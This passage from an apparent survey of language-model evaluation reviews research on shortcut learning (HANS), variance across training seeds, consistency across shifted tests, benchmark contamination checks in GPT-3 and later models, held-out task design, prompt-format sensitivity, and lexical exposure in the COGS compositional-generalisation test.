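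The comparison supports crediting the combination of a Transformer and BERT-style pretraining, but not either one alone, because Hendrycks and colleagues did not test a Transformer without pretraining or an LSTM pretrained like BERT. They point out that the amount of text cannot fully explain the difference, since some of the older models used GloVe word vectors learned from roughly 840 billion tokens, while BERT trained on about 3 billion. They suggest that more varied text helps, because RoBERTa held up better than the larger BERT, but RoBERTa also trained longer and with an improved procedure. Size alone did not help in their experiments, where larger versions of BERT lost as much on shifted text as smaller ones.

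Tu and colleagues (2020) offered a more specific explanation of why pretrained models do better on tests such as HANS. According to *Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training* (Bandel, Goldberg and Elazar, 2022), they argued that the models generalise from the few fine-tuning examples that contradict the shortcut. For word overlap, MNLI has 261 such examples among its 392,702 training pairs, or less than 0.1%. Tu and colleagues found that larger models and longer fine-tuning slightly improved this generalisation, while Bandel and colleagues found a much larger effect on the word-overlap part of HANS. The figures from Bandel and colleagues, in per cent, are medians of six runs with different seeds and learning rates.

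| Model | Passes through MNLI | MNLI | HANS, shortcut right | HANS, shortcut wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, smaller | 1 | 83.8 | 97.3 | 3.6 |
| BERT, smaller | 6 | 84.5 | 62.0 | 43.5 |
| BERT, larger | 1 | 84.9 | 91.1 | 27.6 |
| BERT, larger | 6 | 85.8 | 82.6 | 68.0 |
| RoBERTa, smaller | 1 | 85.9 | 99.4 | 9.7 |
| RoBERTa, smaller | 6 | 87.1 | 98.0 | 76.8 |
| RoBERTa, larger | 1 | 87.8 | 99.8 | 81.4 |
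| RoBERTa, larger | 6 | 89.3 | 99.6 | 92.4 |

Bandel and colleagues measure reliance on the shortcut by subtracting the last column from the one before it. The difference fell from 93.7 to 18.5 when the smaller BERT was fine-tuned for longer, which looks like a great improvement. But its average over the two columns only rose from about 50% to 53%, so it no longer answered "entailment" every time but still hadn't learned to tell the pairs apart. The larger RoBERTa had learned to tell them apart, with a median accuracy of 96%. Little of this shows in the MNLI scores, which rose by at most 1.5 points with six passes instead of one.

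All four models were fine-tuned on the same examples, so the differences between them after the same number of passes must come mainly from the pretrained models, whether from their size, their text or how long they trained. If Tu and colleagues are right, though, the benefit of pretraining also depends on the fine-tuning data. Pretraining would help a model learn more from a few counterexamples, but would help much less if MNLI contained none. The two causes would then interact, so pretraining would not account for a fixed share of the HANS score.

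Bandel and colleagues also looked for signs of this ability before fine-tuning. On 3,000 unseen sentences, the larger models had lower perplexity (a measure of how poorly a model predicts text) than the smaller models, by 15% to 33% on improbable sentences but only 4% to 8% on probable ones. This fits the idea that larger pretrained models learn better from rare cases, but does not show that the same ability produces the gains on HANS.

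### One hundred fine-tunings of the same BERT

BERT's score of 16% on the pairs where word overlap gives the wrong answer came from a single fine-tuning run. To see how much such a score depends on chance, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned the smaller BERT on MNLI 100 times. The runs started from the same pretrained weights and used the same examples and settings, differing only in the random seed.

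| Test | Lowest | Highest | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 83.6% | 84.8% | 84% |
| HANS, where word overlap fails | 5% | 55% | 28% |
| HANS, where unbroken strings fail | 1% | 14% | 5% |
| HANS, where grammatical units fail | 3% | 24% | 13% |

On HANS pairs where the hypothesis swaps the premise's subject and object, such as "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor", accuracy ranged from 0% to 66% across runs. On MNLI, even the runs' individual answers were similar, with any two runs agreeing on 93.1% of the pairs on average.

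The standard deviation of the word-overlap scores was 12 points. This part of HANS has 5,000 pairs, so if they were independent, the choice of test items would account for a standard error of only about √(0.28 × 0.72 / 5,000), or 0.6 points. A larger test would therefore not have made the result much more certain. If two methods varied this much and had the same average score, the gap between one run of each would have a standard deviation of √2 × 12, or about 17 points.

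BERT's advantage over the three older models still holds after this check. The worst of the 100 runs scored 5% on cases where word overlap fails, while the older models scored 1% or 2%, although their scores also came from single runs.

McCoy and colleagues suggest that many different sets of weights fit MNLI equally well, and that small chance differences in training determine which one a run reaches. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a follow-up by Juneja and colleagues, who found that runs that did relatively well on examples where relying on word overlap fails lie in a different "basin" from runs that did badly. A basin is a region of possible weights where training error stays low, and weights with higher error separate the two basins.

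In-distribution scores can vary more than they did on MNLI. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports fine-tuning each size of BERT 1,000 times on paraphrase recognition. The standard deviation of the test score was 0.80 points for the smaller BERT and 2.24 for the larger. Most of the smaller model's variation came from the particular test items, and its estimated standard deviation on unlimited new items was only 0.21 points. For the larger model, that estimate was 2.08 points, so some seeds did produce better models than others.

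### Separating pretraining seeds from fine-tuning seeds

All 100 runs shared one pretrained BERT, which itself came from a training run with a seed. If s is the pretraining seed and t the fine-tuning seed, a score can be written as

score(s, t) = θ + a(s) + b(s, t),

where θ is the average for the method over all seeds, a(s) is the effect of the pretraining seed and b(s, t) is the effect of the fine-tuning run. With only one s, a(s) is the same in every run, and no number of fine-tunings will separate it from θ. McCoy and colleagues expected even more variation if someone repeated the pretraining too.

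Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) did so in *The MultiBERTs*, pretraining the smaller BERT 25 times with different seeds. Each run took about four and a half days on 16 of Google's cloud processors. They then fine-tuned each of the 25 models several times. Averaging the fine-tuning runs of one pretrained model largely cancels b, so comparing these averages across the 25 models shows how much a varies.

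To estimate how far they can trust an overall average, they draw 25 pretrained models at random from the 25, allowing repeats, do the same with the test items, and recompute the average. They repeat this 1,000 times, and the spread of the resulting averages reflects chance in both the choice of models and the choice of test items.

Their worked example concerns gender bias. A system has to decide which person a pronoun refers to in sentences about 60 occupations, and the bias score is the correlation between the system's leanings and the actual share of women in each occupation. As with MNLI and HANS, models that scored alike on the ordinary measure differed widely on a more specific one. Accuracy was 62.6%, give or take 1.2 points, across pretraining seeds, but the bias score ranged from about 0.1 to 0.7. The pretraining seed accounted for a large part of this range, and retraining the classifier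 on top of each BERT accounted for some of it.

Sellam and colleagues then tried to reduce the bias by training each of the 25 models further on text with the gender of pronouns swapped at random. The average bias score fell from 0.42 to 0.26, and they could be confident in this effect because they compared each model with its own earlier version (p = 0.001). When they pretrained 25 new models entirely on such text, the average was 0.19, but the evidence of a further reduction was weak (p = 0.13). If they had allowed for chance in the seeds but not in the choice of occupations, they would have obtained p = 0.005 and probably reported a further reduction.

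### Seven shifted tests at once

Repeated runs make a HANS score more reliable, but HANS is only one shifted test. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (December 2025), Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues checked whether doing well on one shifted test predicts doing well on another. Their pretrained models were four sizes of Meta's OPT and three of the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo2. They fine-tuned each model on 32, 64 or 128 examples from either SNLI or MNLI, with three runs in each case. The models answered "Yes" or "No" to whether the hypothesis follows. The researchers dropped the neutral pairs, so guessing gives 50% accuracy.

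The table gives average accuracy for the largest model in each family after fine-tuning on 128 SNLI examples.

| Test | Content | OPT, 30 billion weights | OLMo2, 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI (not shifted) | Image captions | 96.1 | 98.0 |
| MNLI | Ten genres | 86.0 | 84.1 |
| WNLI | Pronoun reference | 52.0 | 73.9 |
| SciTail | Science exam questions | 76.8 | 60.7 |
| RTE | General inference | 70.7 | 70.9 |
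| HANS | Structural shortcuts | 58.8 | 66.7 |
| ANLI | Pairs written to fool earlier models | 53.0 | 65.4 |
| PAWS | Near-identical sentences with words rearranged | 49.7 | 69.6 |

OPT scores 16 points higher than OLMo2 on SciTail but 20 points lower on PAWS, so a researcher who used only one of these datasets would miss the reversal.

These two models differ in many ways, so Boglioni and colleagues also looked within each model's fine-tuning. They tested it at several checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. Simply correlating the scores on two shifted tests would not tell them much, because most scores rise as the model gets better at the task it is training on. They therefore removed that common cause. For each shifted test d, they fitted a curve f_d that predicts the score on d from the in-distribution score, and calculated how far each checkpoint t was above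 or below it:

e_d(t) = s_d(t) − f_d(s_in(t))

Here s_d(t) is the checkpoint's score on test d and s_in(t) is its in-distribution score. The partial correlation between two shifted tests is then

ρ(d₁, d₂) = corr(e_d₁, e_d₂).

Suppose a checkpoint scores 85% in-distribution, and the curves predict 60% on HANS and 70% on RTE. If it scores 64% and 73%, its residuals are +4 and +3. If checkpoints that score above the prediction on HANS usually do so on RTE as well, ρ is positive, and success on one test helps predict success on the other beyond what general progress on the task explains.

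Boglioni and colleagues found that scores on the same two tests could have a positive partial correlation in one model and a negative one in another. The correlations did not become stronger with model size or depend clearly on whether the model had trained on SNLI or MNLI. A good HANS score is therefore poor evidence that a model will do well on PAWS or SciTail, even for someone who already knows the model's in-distribution score.

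Some of this inconsistency may be noise. OPT scored close to 50% on WNLI, ANLI and PAWS, so it was nearly guessing, and there is little reason to expect changes in its scores to match anything else. The models also trained on very few examples. This weakens the case that abilities on different tests are unrelated, but it doesn't weaken the advice to use several tests.

Boglioni and colleagues also could not rule out contamination, meaning that OPT or OLMo2 had seen some of the test items in pretraining. Two detection methods gave mostly inconclusive results, and OLMo2's training data, though public, was harder to search than they had expected. They think it unlikely that the models had simply memorised the tests, because the models' scores were modest. All seven tests are shifted relative to the fine-tuning data, but nobody has established that they are shifted relative to the pretraining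 data.

### One pretraining run at different moments

In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (September 2026), Wen, Wu and colleagues found variation even within a single pretraining run. They tested saved checkpoints of OLMo3, a later open-data model from the Allen Institute, by prompting them without fine-tuning. In one test, as in HANS, an easy pattern competes with the real task. The prompt contains 32 solved sums whose answers run 1, 2, 3 and so on, followed by a sum that breaks the sequence. If the last worked answer is 3 and the next sum is 68 − 60, a model that continues the pattern answers 4 and one that does the arithmetic answers 8.

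| Pretraining tokens so far | Accuracy of OLMo3-32B |
|---|---|
| 2.17 trillion | 81% |
| 2.19 trillion | 0% |
| 2.21 trillion | 81.7% |

The test has 494 questions, so the choice of questions could shift these scores by only a few points. Wen and colleagues found similar swings in other tests, including one where the worked examples reverse the labels for positive and negative reviews. They also found them in Apertus, another open-data model family. Larger models followed the real task more often than smaller ones, but they also switched back and forth.

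They tested several ordinary explanations:

- **Noisy evaluation.** On ten common data sets, including mathematics problems and general knowledge, scores stayed steady from checkpoint to checkpoint. In the sums test they compared the probabilities of set answers, so badly formatted replies cannot explain the swings.
- **The choice of metric.** Accuracy can jump when the underlying probabilities change only a little, but the probability of the right answer minus that of the wrong one swung as well.
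- **Unstable training.** One further training step hardly changed the model's answers, even with a large step size. Averaging the weights of five checkpoints reduced the swings without removing them.
- **Too little training.** The models had trained on between 9 and 90 times as much text as a standard rule recommends for their size.

The third check is less conclusive than the others. The checkpoints in the table are many training steps (20 billion tokens) apart, so a drift too slow to notice in one step could still account for the change. Wen and colleagues suspect that general methods and shallow patterns compete for the model's limited capacity, and that the text in each stretch of training determines which prevails. In a small experiment on the sums test, they continued training one checkpoint on text chosen to favour either the arithmetic or the pattern, and its behaviour settled in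 the intended direction. This supports their view of the text's role, but doesn't directly show competition for capacity.

The swings on different tests often did not occur at the same checkpoints, much as Boglioni and colleagues had found in fine-tuning. With the labels reversed, the correlation across checkpoints was only 0.43 between two sets of film reviews, but it was high between paraphrased versions of the same set.

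The choice of checkpoint also affected models after further training. Wen and colleagues took one checkpoint that did well on their tests, at 4.5 trillion tokens, and one that did badly, at 4.9 trillion, and fine-tuned both on the same mathematics data. The earlier checkpoint then scored 36.3% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and the later one scored 29.8%. The earlier checkpoint also did better than the one from the end of pretraining. The 6.5-point difference is probably larger than is typical, because they picked the two checkpoints for their contrast. But a laboratory that compares two pretraining methods using one final checkpoint of each could find a gap of this kind when neither method is better, and fine-tuning those two checkpoints repeatedly would not reveal the mistake.

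## GPT-3 and the move from training sets to prompts

BERT and its successors had to be fine-tuned before they could be tested on GLUE or HANS, so researchers at least knew which examples of the task a model had been trained on. OpenAI dropped this step when it tested GPT-3 in 2020 and put each task into the model's input text instead. This made testing much easier, but made it harder to know whether a test item was new to the model.

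### One model and no fine-tuning

In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) trained a Transformer with 175 billion weights, about ten times as many as any earlier model of its kind. They trained it on 300 billion tokens of text. About 60% of this came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and the rest came from other web pages, books and Wikipedia.

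Brown and colleagues had two main objections to fine-tuning. It requires thousands of labelled examples for every new task, and a large model trained on such a narrow set may pick up its accidental patterns, a risk for which they cited McCoy and colleagues' results on HANS. People, by contrast, can often do a new language task after a short instruction or a couple of examples. Brown and colleagues therefore tested GPT-3 by prompting alone, with no worked examples (zero-shot), one example (one-shot), or as many as fitted into the input, usually between 10 and 100 (few-shot).

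COPA, one of the SuperGLUE tasks, asks for the more plausible cause or effect of an event. One of its prompts reads "My body cast a shadow over the grass because", and the two possible endings are "the sun was rising" and "the grass was cut". In the few-shot test, 32 solved items come first. GPT-3 does not have to write anything. A program calculates how probable each ending is according to the model, and marks the item as correct if the right ending gets the higher score. For an ending c made up of n tokens, the usual score is

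score(c) = (1/n) × Σ log P(cᵢ | prompt, c₁, …, cᵢ₋₁).

Dividing by n can change the answer. Suppose one ending has four tokens with a probability of 0.2 each, and the other has two tokens with a probability of 0.1 each. The whole endings have probabilities of 0.0016 and 0.01, so the second would win, but the first wins on the average per token. For three sets of multiple-choice questions, Brown and colleagues used a different rule, which corrects for endings that are common in any context:

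P(ending | prompt) / P(ending | "Answer:").

They chose this rule because it gave higher scores on development items. This is a small example of how the evaluation set-up can affect a result without any change to the model.

The table compares some of the results with those of the best earlier system. DROP is scored by word overlap with the right answer, and the other tests by accuracy.

| Test | Zero-shot | One-shot | Few-shot | Best earlier system |
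|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 64.3 | 68.0 | 71.2 | 68.0 |
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 76.2 | 72.5 | 86.4 | 68.0 |
| HellaSwag (choosing an ending) | 78.9 | 78.1 | 79.3 | 85.6 |
| WebQuestions (general knowledge) | 14.4 | 25.3 | 41.5 | 45.5 |
| DROP (reading and arithmetic) | 23.6 | 34.3 | 36.5 | 89.1 |

On SuperGLUE, GPT-3 averaged 71.8 with 32 examples per task. The larger BERT had scored 69.0 after fine-tuning on about 125,000 examples, and the best fine-tuned system scored 89.0. GPT-3 was at chance on WiC, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, and only slightly above chance on ANLI.

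GPT-3 differs from BERT in too many ways to tell from these scores what any one change contributed. A comparison within the GPT-3 family is more informative. Brown and colleagues trained eight models, from 125 million to 175 billion weights, on 300 billion tokens each. The gap between zero-shot and few-shot scores often grew with model size, which is fairly good evidence that larger models make better use of worked examples.

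### What happened to the held-out set

With prompting, a benchmark's training set supplies only a few worked examples. Brown and colleagues drew these examples at random and used development sets, where they existed, to choose how many to include. Everything else GPT-3 used for a task came from pretraining, so the pretraining corpus took over the role of the training set.

A random split keeps test items out of the training data, apart from any duplicates, but nobody had split that corpus from the tests. The web crawl may have collected the test set from a public site, or the pages that the test's writers drew on. Researchers now have to check the corpus to find out whether an item was held out, and those who do not are relying on an assumed shift between training and test data.

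A model can also have practised a task without having seen the test items. Sanh, Webson and colleagues (2021), in *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, point out that many websites consist of trivia questions and their answers, the kind of data one would use to train a system for TriviaQA. Brown and colleagues say they can't tell how far few-shot prompting teaches GPT-3 a task and how far it helps the model recognise one it already knows. They think the balance varies by task, and that GPT-3 probably learns to unscramble words from the prompt but must have learned to translate in pretraining.

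### GPT-3's overlap check

Brown and colleagues did try to keep the test items out of the corpus, and then to measure the effect of those that remained.

1. Before training, a program searched the corpus for any run of 13 words (a 13-gram) that also appeared in a development or test set, ignoring case and punctuation. It cut out the match with a 200-character window around it, and removed a document entirely if this left more than ten pieces. It ignored 13-grams found in more than ten training documents, since most of these were stock phrases or legal boilerplate.
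2. A bug made the program fail on long documents such as books. Retraining GPT-3 would have cost too much, so the overlaps stayed in.
3. After training, they searched again for the test items that remained. For most tasks they used runs of between 8 and 13 words, depending on the length of the benchmark's shorter items. An item was "dirty" if it shared even one such run with any training document, and "clean" otherwise.
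4. They compared GPT-3's score on the clean items with its score on the full benchmark. A clean score more than 1% or 2% worse would suggest that memorised items had inflated the result.

The rule was deliberately strict. OpenAI even searched the whole corpus, although GPT-3 had trained on only about 40% of the filtered Common Crawl documents.

| Benchmark | Share of items clean | All items | Dirty items | Clean items |
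|---|---|---|---|---|
| QuAC (questions in a dialogue) | 1% | 44.3 | 44.3 | 54.1 |
| DROP | 7% | 36.5 | 37.0 | 29.5 |
| Winograd (pronoun reference) | 40% | 88.6 | 90.2 | 86.2 |
| LAMBADA | 57% | 86.4 | 86.9 | 86.0 |
| PIQA (everyday physics) | 71% | 82.3 | 89.9 | 79.3 |
| HellaSwag | 98% | 79.3 | 86.2 | 79.2 |

A quarter of the benchmarks had more than half of their items flagged as possibly contaminated, but scores on the unflagged items were usually close to scores on the full benchmark. Brown and colleagues concluded that either their rule greatly overestimated contamination or contamination had little effect on scores.

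*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* also reports a manual inspection of the suspicious cases. It omits six language-modelling tests, including four based on Wikipedia, because most or all of their text was in the training corpus. For QuAC and DROP, every match inspected contained the passage but not the questions and answers. In an unscrambling task, many matches were trivial, such as "kayak = kayak". More seriously, 132 of Winograd's 273 items were in the training data, though in a different format. The paper keeps the Winograd and PIQA scores but marks them with an asterisk. LAMBADA also had substantial genuine contamination, which the paper notes alongside the result.

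### What close scores can show

If w is the share of dirty items, and D and C are the accuracies on dirty and clean items, the full score is wD + (1 − w)C. It follows that

full score − clean score = w(D − C).

On HellaSwag, GPT-3 scored 7 points higher on dirty items than on clean ones, but only 1.5% of the items were dirty, so the full score was just 0.1 points above the clean score. This suggests that contamination barely affected the full score, provided the rule found all the contaminated items. GPT-3 may still have benefited from training on individual items.

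The gap between dirty and clean items can itself have two causes:

D − C = m + h,

where m is what the model gains from having met the dirty items and h is how much easier those items would have been anyway. PIQA's gap is 10.6 points, with a standard error of about 1.7, so chance is not a plausible explanation. Brown and colleagues found a similar drop on the clean items in a model 25 times smaller, which had far less capacity to memorise. They therefore suspect that items copied from web pages are simply easier. If h is the same for both models, this is a good argument, because a large m in GPT-3 alone would have made its gap bigger. They admit that they can't prove it.

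Brown and colleagues also attribute the low clean score on DROP to a difference in the kind of item that survives the filter. But if clean items can be harder, they can also be easier, and then the comparison may hide memorisation. Suppose a model with no prior exposure would answer 80% of the clean items and 70% of the dirty ones correctly, and memorisation adds 10 points on the dirty items. Both groups would then score 80%, and the check would not detect the memorisation. Brown and colleagues recognise this possibility but think it unlikely across so many benchmarks, and they saw no noticeable difference in the pattern for small models. This is a reasonable defence of the results as a whole, but it gives much less assurance about any single benchmark.

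Rewording is a more basic problem. If someone changes the thirteenth word of a 25-word sentence, the longest remaining match is 12 words and a 13-gram search misses it. *Investigating Data Contamination for Pre-training Language Models* (2024) notes that a rephrased sentence may share no n-gram with the original, and that the right length of match depends on the benchmark. Many sentences in the SST-2 film reviews have fewer than eight words, so an 8-gram rule cannot match them, while a very short match may carry little meaning. A reworded copy also leaves its test item in the "clean" group. If such copies raise the clean and dirty scores equally, comparing the two will not reveal them. Later experiments have shown that overlap filters miss paraphrased test items.

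Developers nevertheless went on using string matching. Google's *GLaM* (2021) applied a version of GPT-3's method to a corpus of 1.6 trillion tokens, and found very few clean items on some benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Clean in GPT-3's check | Clean in GLaM's check |
|---|---|---|
| ANLI, first round | 80% | 3.8% |
| BoolQ | 40% | 7.9% |
| DROP | 7% | 1.8% |

With so few clean items, their average is imprecise, and they may be quite unlike the rest. However, the flagged items are not necessarily compromised. Sanh and colleagues searched a different corpus for ANLI and found matches for 337 of 1,000 premises but only 6 of 1,000 hypotheses. A model that has seen the premise still has to work out whether a new hypothesis follows from it. *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (2023) reports that OpenAI counted a shared string of 50 characters as contamination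 for GPT-4. It credits string matching with speed and simplicity, but warns that a small difference in wording can defeat it.

### Holding out whole tasks

Another approach is to hold out a whole type of task. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned a Google model with 137 billion weights on 62 existing data sets rewritten as instructions, and called the result FLAN. They sorted the data sets into twelve clusters, such as translation, sentiment and sentence inference. They fine-tuned a separate model for each cluster they tested, leaving out every data set in that cluster. FLAN beat zero-shot GPT-3 on 20 of 25 data sets. For that count, the researchers used labelled development examples to choose the best instruction, although the model itself was tested zero-shot.

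Sanh and colleagues did something similar with T0, a version of T5 with 11 billion weights. They trained one model, held out four types of task, and reported the median result over all their prompts instead of choosing the best. The table compares T0 with the same pretrained model before fine-tuning.

| Held-out test | Before | T0 |
|---|---|---|
| RTE (sentence inference) | 51.8 | 81.2 |
| ANLI, first round (sentence inference) | 32.9 | 44.7 |
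| StoryCloze (choosing an ending) | 48.9 | 94.7 |
| Winogrande (pronoun reference) | 50.7 | 60.5 |
| HellaSwag (choosing an ending) | 27.7 | 33.7 |

The pretraining is the same in both columns, so the gains must come from the added fine-tuning. This is a much better comparison than T0 against GPT-3, which differ in nearly everything, but it does not show what the fine-tuning did. The fine-tuning may have taught the model something that carries over to new tasks, or mainly taught it to answer in the expected form, which could also have helped it use whatever it had memorised in pretraining.

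Whether these tasks were unseen depends on how one separates tasks. Deciding whether two sentences are paraphrases is close to deciding whether one follows from the other, since two sentences with the same meaning entail each other. Wei and colleagues therefore removed paraphrase data when testing inference, but Sanh and colleagues kept it. They argue that inference runs in one direction and paraphrase in both. They also report finding almost no paraphrases among the entailment pairs in ANLI and RTE, and note that in earlier work training on paraphrases first had lowered a model's score on RTE. However, they held out sentence completion because it might be too similar to inference.

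Both decisions are defensible, but "unseen" means something different in each case. T0 did better than FLAN on RTE and worse on ANLI, so the results don't suggest that paraphrase data gave T0 a general advantage in inference. Retraining T0 without its three paraphrase data sets would test this more directly.

Other boundaries are just as uncertain. Sanh and colleagues grouped tasks mostly by format because they found no agreed way to divide question answering by skill. Some question-answering sets consist mostly of questions about what a word refers to, which is the skill tested by the held-out pronoun tasks. Wei and colleagues also acknowledge that assigning tasks to clusters is partly subjective. Leaving a task out of fine-tuning also doesn't remove it from the pretraining corpus. Sanh and colleagues searched that corpus too and found matches for about 9% of HellaSwag items. Those matches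 could matter because the right ending comes from the same web page as the beginning.

### How much the prompt can move a score

A prompted score depends heavily on the wording of the prompt. Sanh and colleagues tested GPT-3 on RTE with ten differently worded prompts. The prompt from Brown and colleagues scored 58.8%, and the other nine had a median of 53.0%, close to guessing. Brown and colleagues had reported 63.5% with the same prompt. The two groups may have tested different models, because Sanh and colleagues used the version of GPT-3 that OpenAI offered to customers, and OpenAI did not say which of its published models this was.

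T0 was also sensitive to the format of the test. Removing the instructions from the HellaSwag prompts raised its median score from 33.7% to 57.9%. On LAMBADA it scored 18.7% with the standard format, 27.8% with a fill-in-the-blank prompt like GPT-3's, and 40.5% when the researchers also used Brown and colleagues' version of the text, with its capital letters and normal spacing intact. Together, the two changes more than doubled the score. Sanh and colleagues suspected that contamination explained part of GPT-3's remaining lead. Brown and colleagues had found 57% of LAMBADA to be clean, a figure that Sanh and colleagues misreported as the share in GPT-3's training data, and GPT-3 did almost as well on the clean share as on the whole test.

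Even punctuation can matter. Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, wrote a grammar that generates prompt formats with the same meaning, varying only such things as separators, spacing, capital letters and the numbering of options. They held the instruction and the worked examples fixed. These are some of the effects they found from a single change:

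| First format | Second format | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Colons after "passage" and "answer" | No colons | 4.3% → 82.6% |
| No space after a double colon | A space | 7.6% → 63.8% |
| Sentences numbered I and II | Sentences lettered A and B | 36.0% → 61.4% |
| Field names in capitals | Field names in lower case | 61.4% → 71.4% |

They picked these examples for their size. Across 53 tasks and several models, including Meta's LLaMA-2, the median gap between the best and worst of ten random formats was 7.5 points. The gap persisted with larger models, more worked examples and instruction tuning. With 320 formats, the median gap was 6.4 points for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and 17.1 for the largest LLaMA-2. These figures are not strictly comparable, because the researchers scored GPT-3.5 by its written answers and LLaMA-2 by the probabilities of the options.

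A format that suits one model may not suit another, so using the same format for every model does not make a comparison fair. When one of the two larger LLaMA-2 models led by at least 2 points in one format, there was a 14% chance that the other led by at least 2 points in a different format. In 76% of these reversals, both leads were statistically significant on 1,000 test items. As with the seeds on HANS, a larger test set would not have removed the problem. Sclar and colleagues recommend reporting the range of scores over plausible formats, though they accept that one good format is enough for an engineer who will always use the model with that format.

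Some of this sensitivity comes from how answers are marked. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) argues that strict answer matching marks correct replies as wrong when their wording is unexpected, and reports much less sensitivity when another language model judges the answers. Sclar and colleagues' results partly support this. A single change of format moved accuracy by at least 5 points in 24% of cases when they matched the text of the answer, but in 11% when they compared the probabilities of the allowed options. Their most extreme examples come from comparing probabilities, so misread replies cannot explain them. However, Wei and colleagues point out that a model may spread its probability over many ways of saying "yes", leaving too little on the listed word.

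Recent work suggests that the problem persists but varies widely between models and tasks. *Format Sensitivity Index* (2026) reports sharp differences between four models tested on seven tasks in five formats. In *FIN-bench-v2* (2025), a collection of tests in Finnish, different wordings often gave similar scores. But in one comparison, four models scored well above 60% when the test compared the probabilities they assigned to possible answers, and close to chance when it listed the answers as multiple-choice options.

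*One prompt is not enough* (2026) shows how the choice of prompts can change a ranking of models. The researchers tested six small models that turn texts into lists of numbers for uses such as search, with about 40 prompts for each of 11 tasks. By choosing the prompts, they could rank any of the six first, including models that came last with the benchmark's default prompts. The researchers deliberately manipulated the ranking, and the models had at most 0.6 billion weights, so the result doesn't show how unstable an ordinary ranking of chatbots is.

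The set-up can even determine which model answers. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes how a safety filter stopped some prompts from reaching Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 when independent testers evaluated it in 2026. Testers who used Anthropic's programming interface received a refusal, which they could either count as a failure or handle by sending the prompt to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In Anthropic's own apps, including its coding tool Claude Code, Opus answered automatically, and Claude Code recorded the switch only in a separate log entry. Testers who didn't search the logs could credit Fable 5 with Opus's work.

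## Test words and numbers already met in pretraining

The overlap check for GPT-3 looked for text copied from test items, but a model can also benefit from having seen parts of an item, such as its words or numbers, in other text. This is a serious problem for tests that depend on keeping certain words out of certain training examples.

### A hedgehog as subject and as object

Compositional generalisation is the ability to understand new combinations of familiar parts. Anyone who understands "John loves Mary" also understands "Mary loves John". Kim and Linzen (2020), in *COGS*, built a test of this ability in which a system translates English sentences into logical forms that state who did what. In slightly simplified notation, one training example is:

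- A hedgehog ate the cake.
- hedgehog(x₁) AND cake(x₄) AND eat.agent(x₂, x₁) AND eat.theme(x₂, x₄)

The subscripts give the positions of words in the sentence, counting from zero. The hedgehog (x₁) is the agent of the eating (x₂), and the cake (x₄) is its theme, the thing affected. No other training example contains "hedgehog", so the system only ever sees it as a subject. In the test it is an object:

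- Emma liked the hedgehog.
- hedgehog(x₃) AND like.agent(x₁, Emma) AND like.theme(x₁, x₃)

To get this right, the system has to combine what it learned about "hedgehog" from one sentence with what it learned about grammatical objects from sentences with other nouns. The output counts as correct only if it matches the right logical form exactly.

COGS has 24,155 training examples and tests 21 kinds of gap, with 1,000 sentences for each. In 18 of them, a familiar word appears in a new role or construction. The other three require new sentence structures, such as clauses nested more deeply than in training. Kim and Linzen trained Transformers and LSTMs on COGS from scratch. The networks scored 96% to 99% on an in-distribution test but only 16% to 35% on the gap sentences, with a standard deviation of 6 to 8 points across seeds.

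Pretrained models did much better. The 220-million-weight version of T5 scored 83% after fine-tuning on COGS. But T5's pretraining corpus, C4, almost certainly contains many sentences in which "hedgehog" is an object. C4 contains no COGS logical forms, so T5 had not seen the answers, but it could have learned from C4 that "hedgehog" behaves like other nouns. COGS was meant to test whether a system could work this out from a single example, and for T5 the intended shift exists only relative to the fine-tuning data.

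Translating into logical forms is a new task for T5, so one could argue that only the fine-tuning data matters. Kim, Linzen and Smolensky (2022), in *Uncontrolled Lexical Exposure Leads to Overestimation of Compositional Generalization in Pretrained Models*, answer that this changes the question to whether a model can adapt to a task when some words are rare in the fine-tuning data. They compare the problem to a classic experiment in which children hear about a made-up animal called a "wug" and have to supply the plural. If the experimenter used "slug" instead, a child who said "slugs" might be remembering the word.

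### Replacing the hedgehog with a "bahufowu"

Kim and colleagues made the controlled words new to T5 in two ways. First, they replaced the words with strings of letters that do not occur in C4, such as "bahufowu". T5 splits these strings into shorter pieces and already has an embedding, or learned vector, for each piece. Second, they gave each controlled word a single new token with an embedding that pretraining had not updated. They fine-tuned T5 five times for each new version of COGS.

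They also added a control for the difficulty of handling any unfamiliar word. Its test sentences keep the word in the role it had in training, as in "The bahufowu ate the donut". The table gives average accuracy in per cent.

| Controlled words | All 21 gaps | 18 word gaps only | Same words in their training role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real English words | 83.3 | 96.3 | 97.3 |
| Long random strings | 68.1 | 78.6 | 78.3 |
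| Short random strings ("dvalcxw") | 69.2 | 79.8 | 75.0 |
| Long pronounceable strings | 69.0 | 79.5 | 73.9 |
| Short pronounceable strings ("bahufowu") | 64.2 | 74.0 | 69.9 |
| New embeddings, random values | 32.3 | 36.8 | 79.3 |
| New embeddings, average of existing ones | 6.0 | 7.0 | 37.9 |
| Embeddings left unused in pretraining | 5.9 | 6.8 | 40.4 |

The score on all 21 gaps fell by 14 to 19 points with new strings and by at least 51 points with new embeddings. Kim and colleagues conclude that earlier work had overestimated how well pretrained models generalise.

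### Whether new words are an unfair handicap

One objection is that T5 may do badly because it has no trained representation of a "bahufowu", rather than because it composes sentences less well than its original score suggests. The control supports this objection for the letter strings. Accuracy was 17 to 22 points lower than with real words when the strings appeared in new roles, and 19 to 27 points lower when they stayed in their training roles. T5 evidently found the strings hard to handle, but putting them in new roles caused no further loss.

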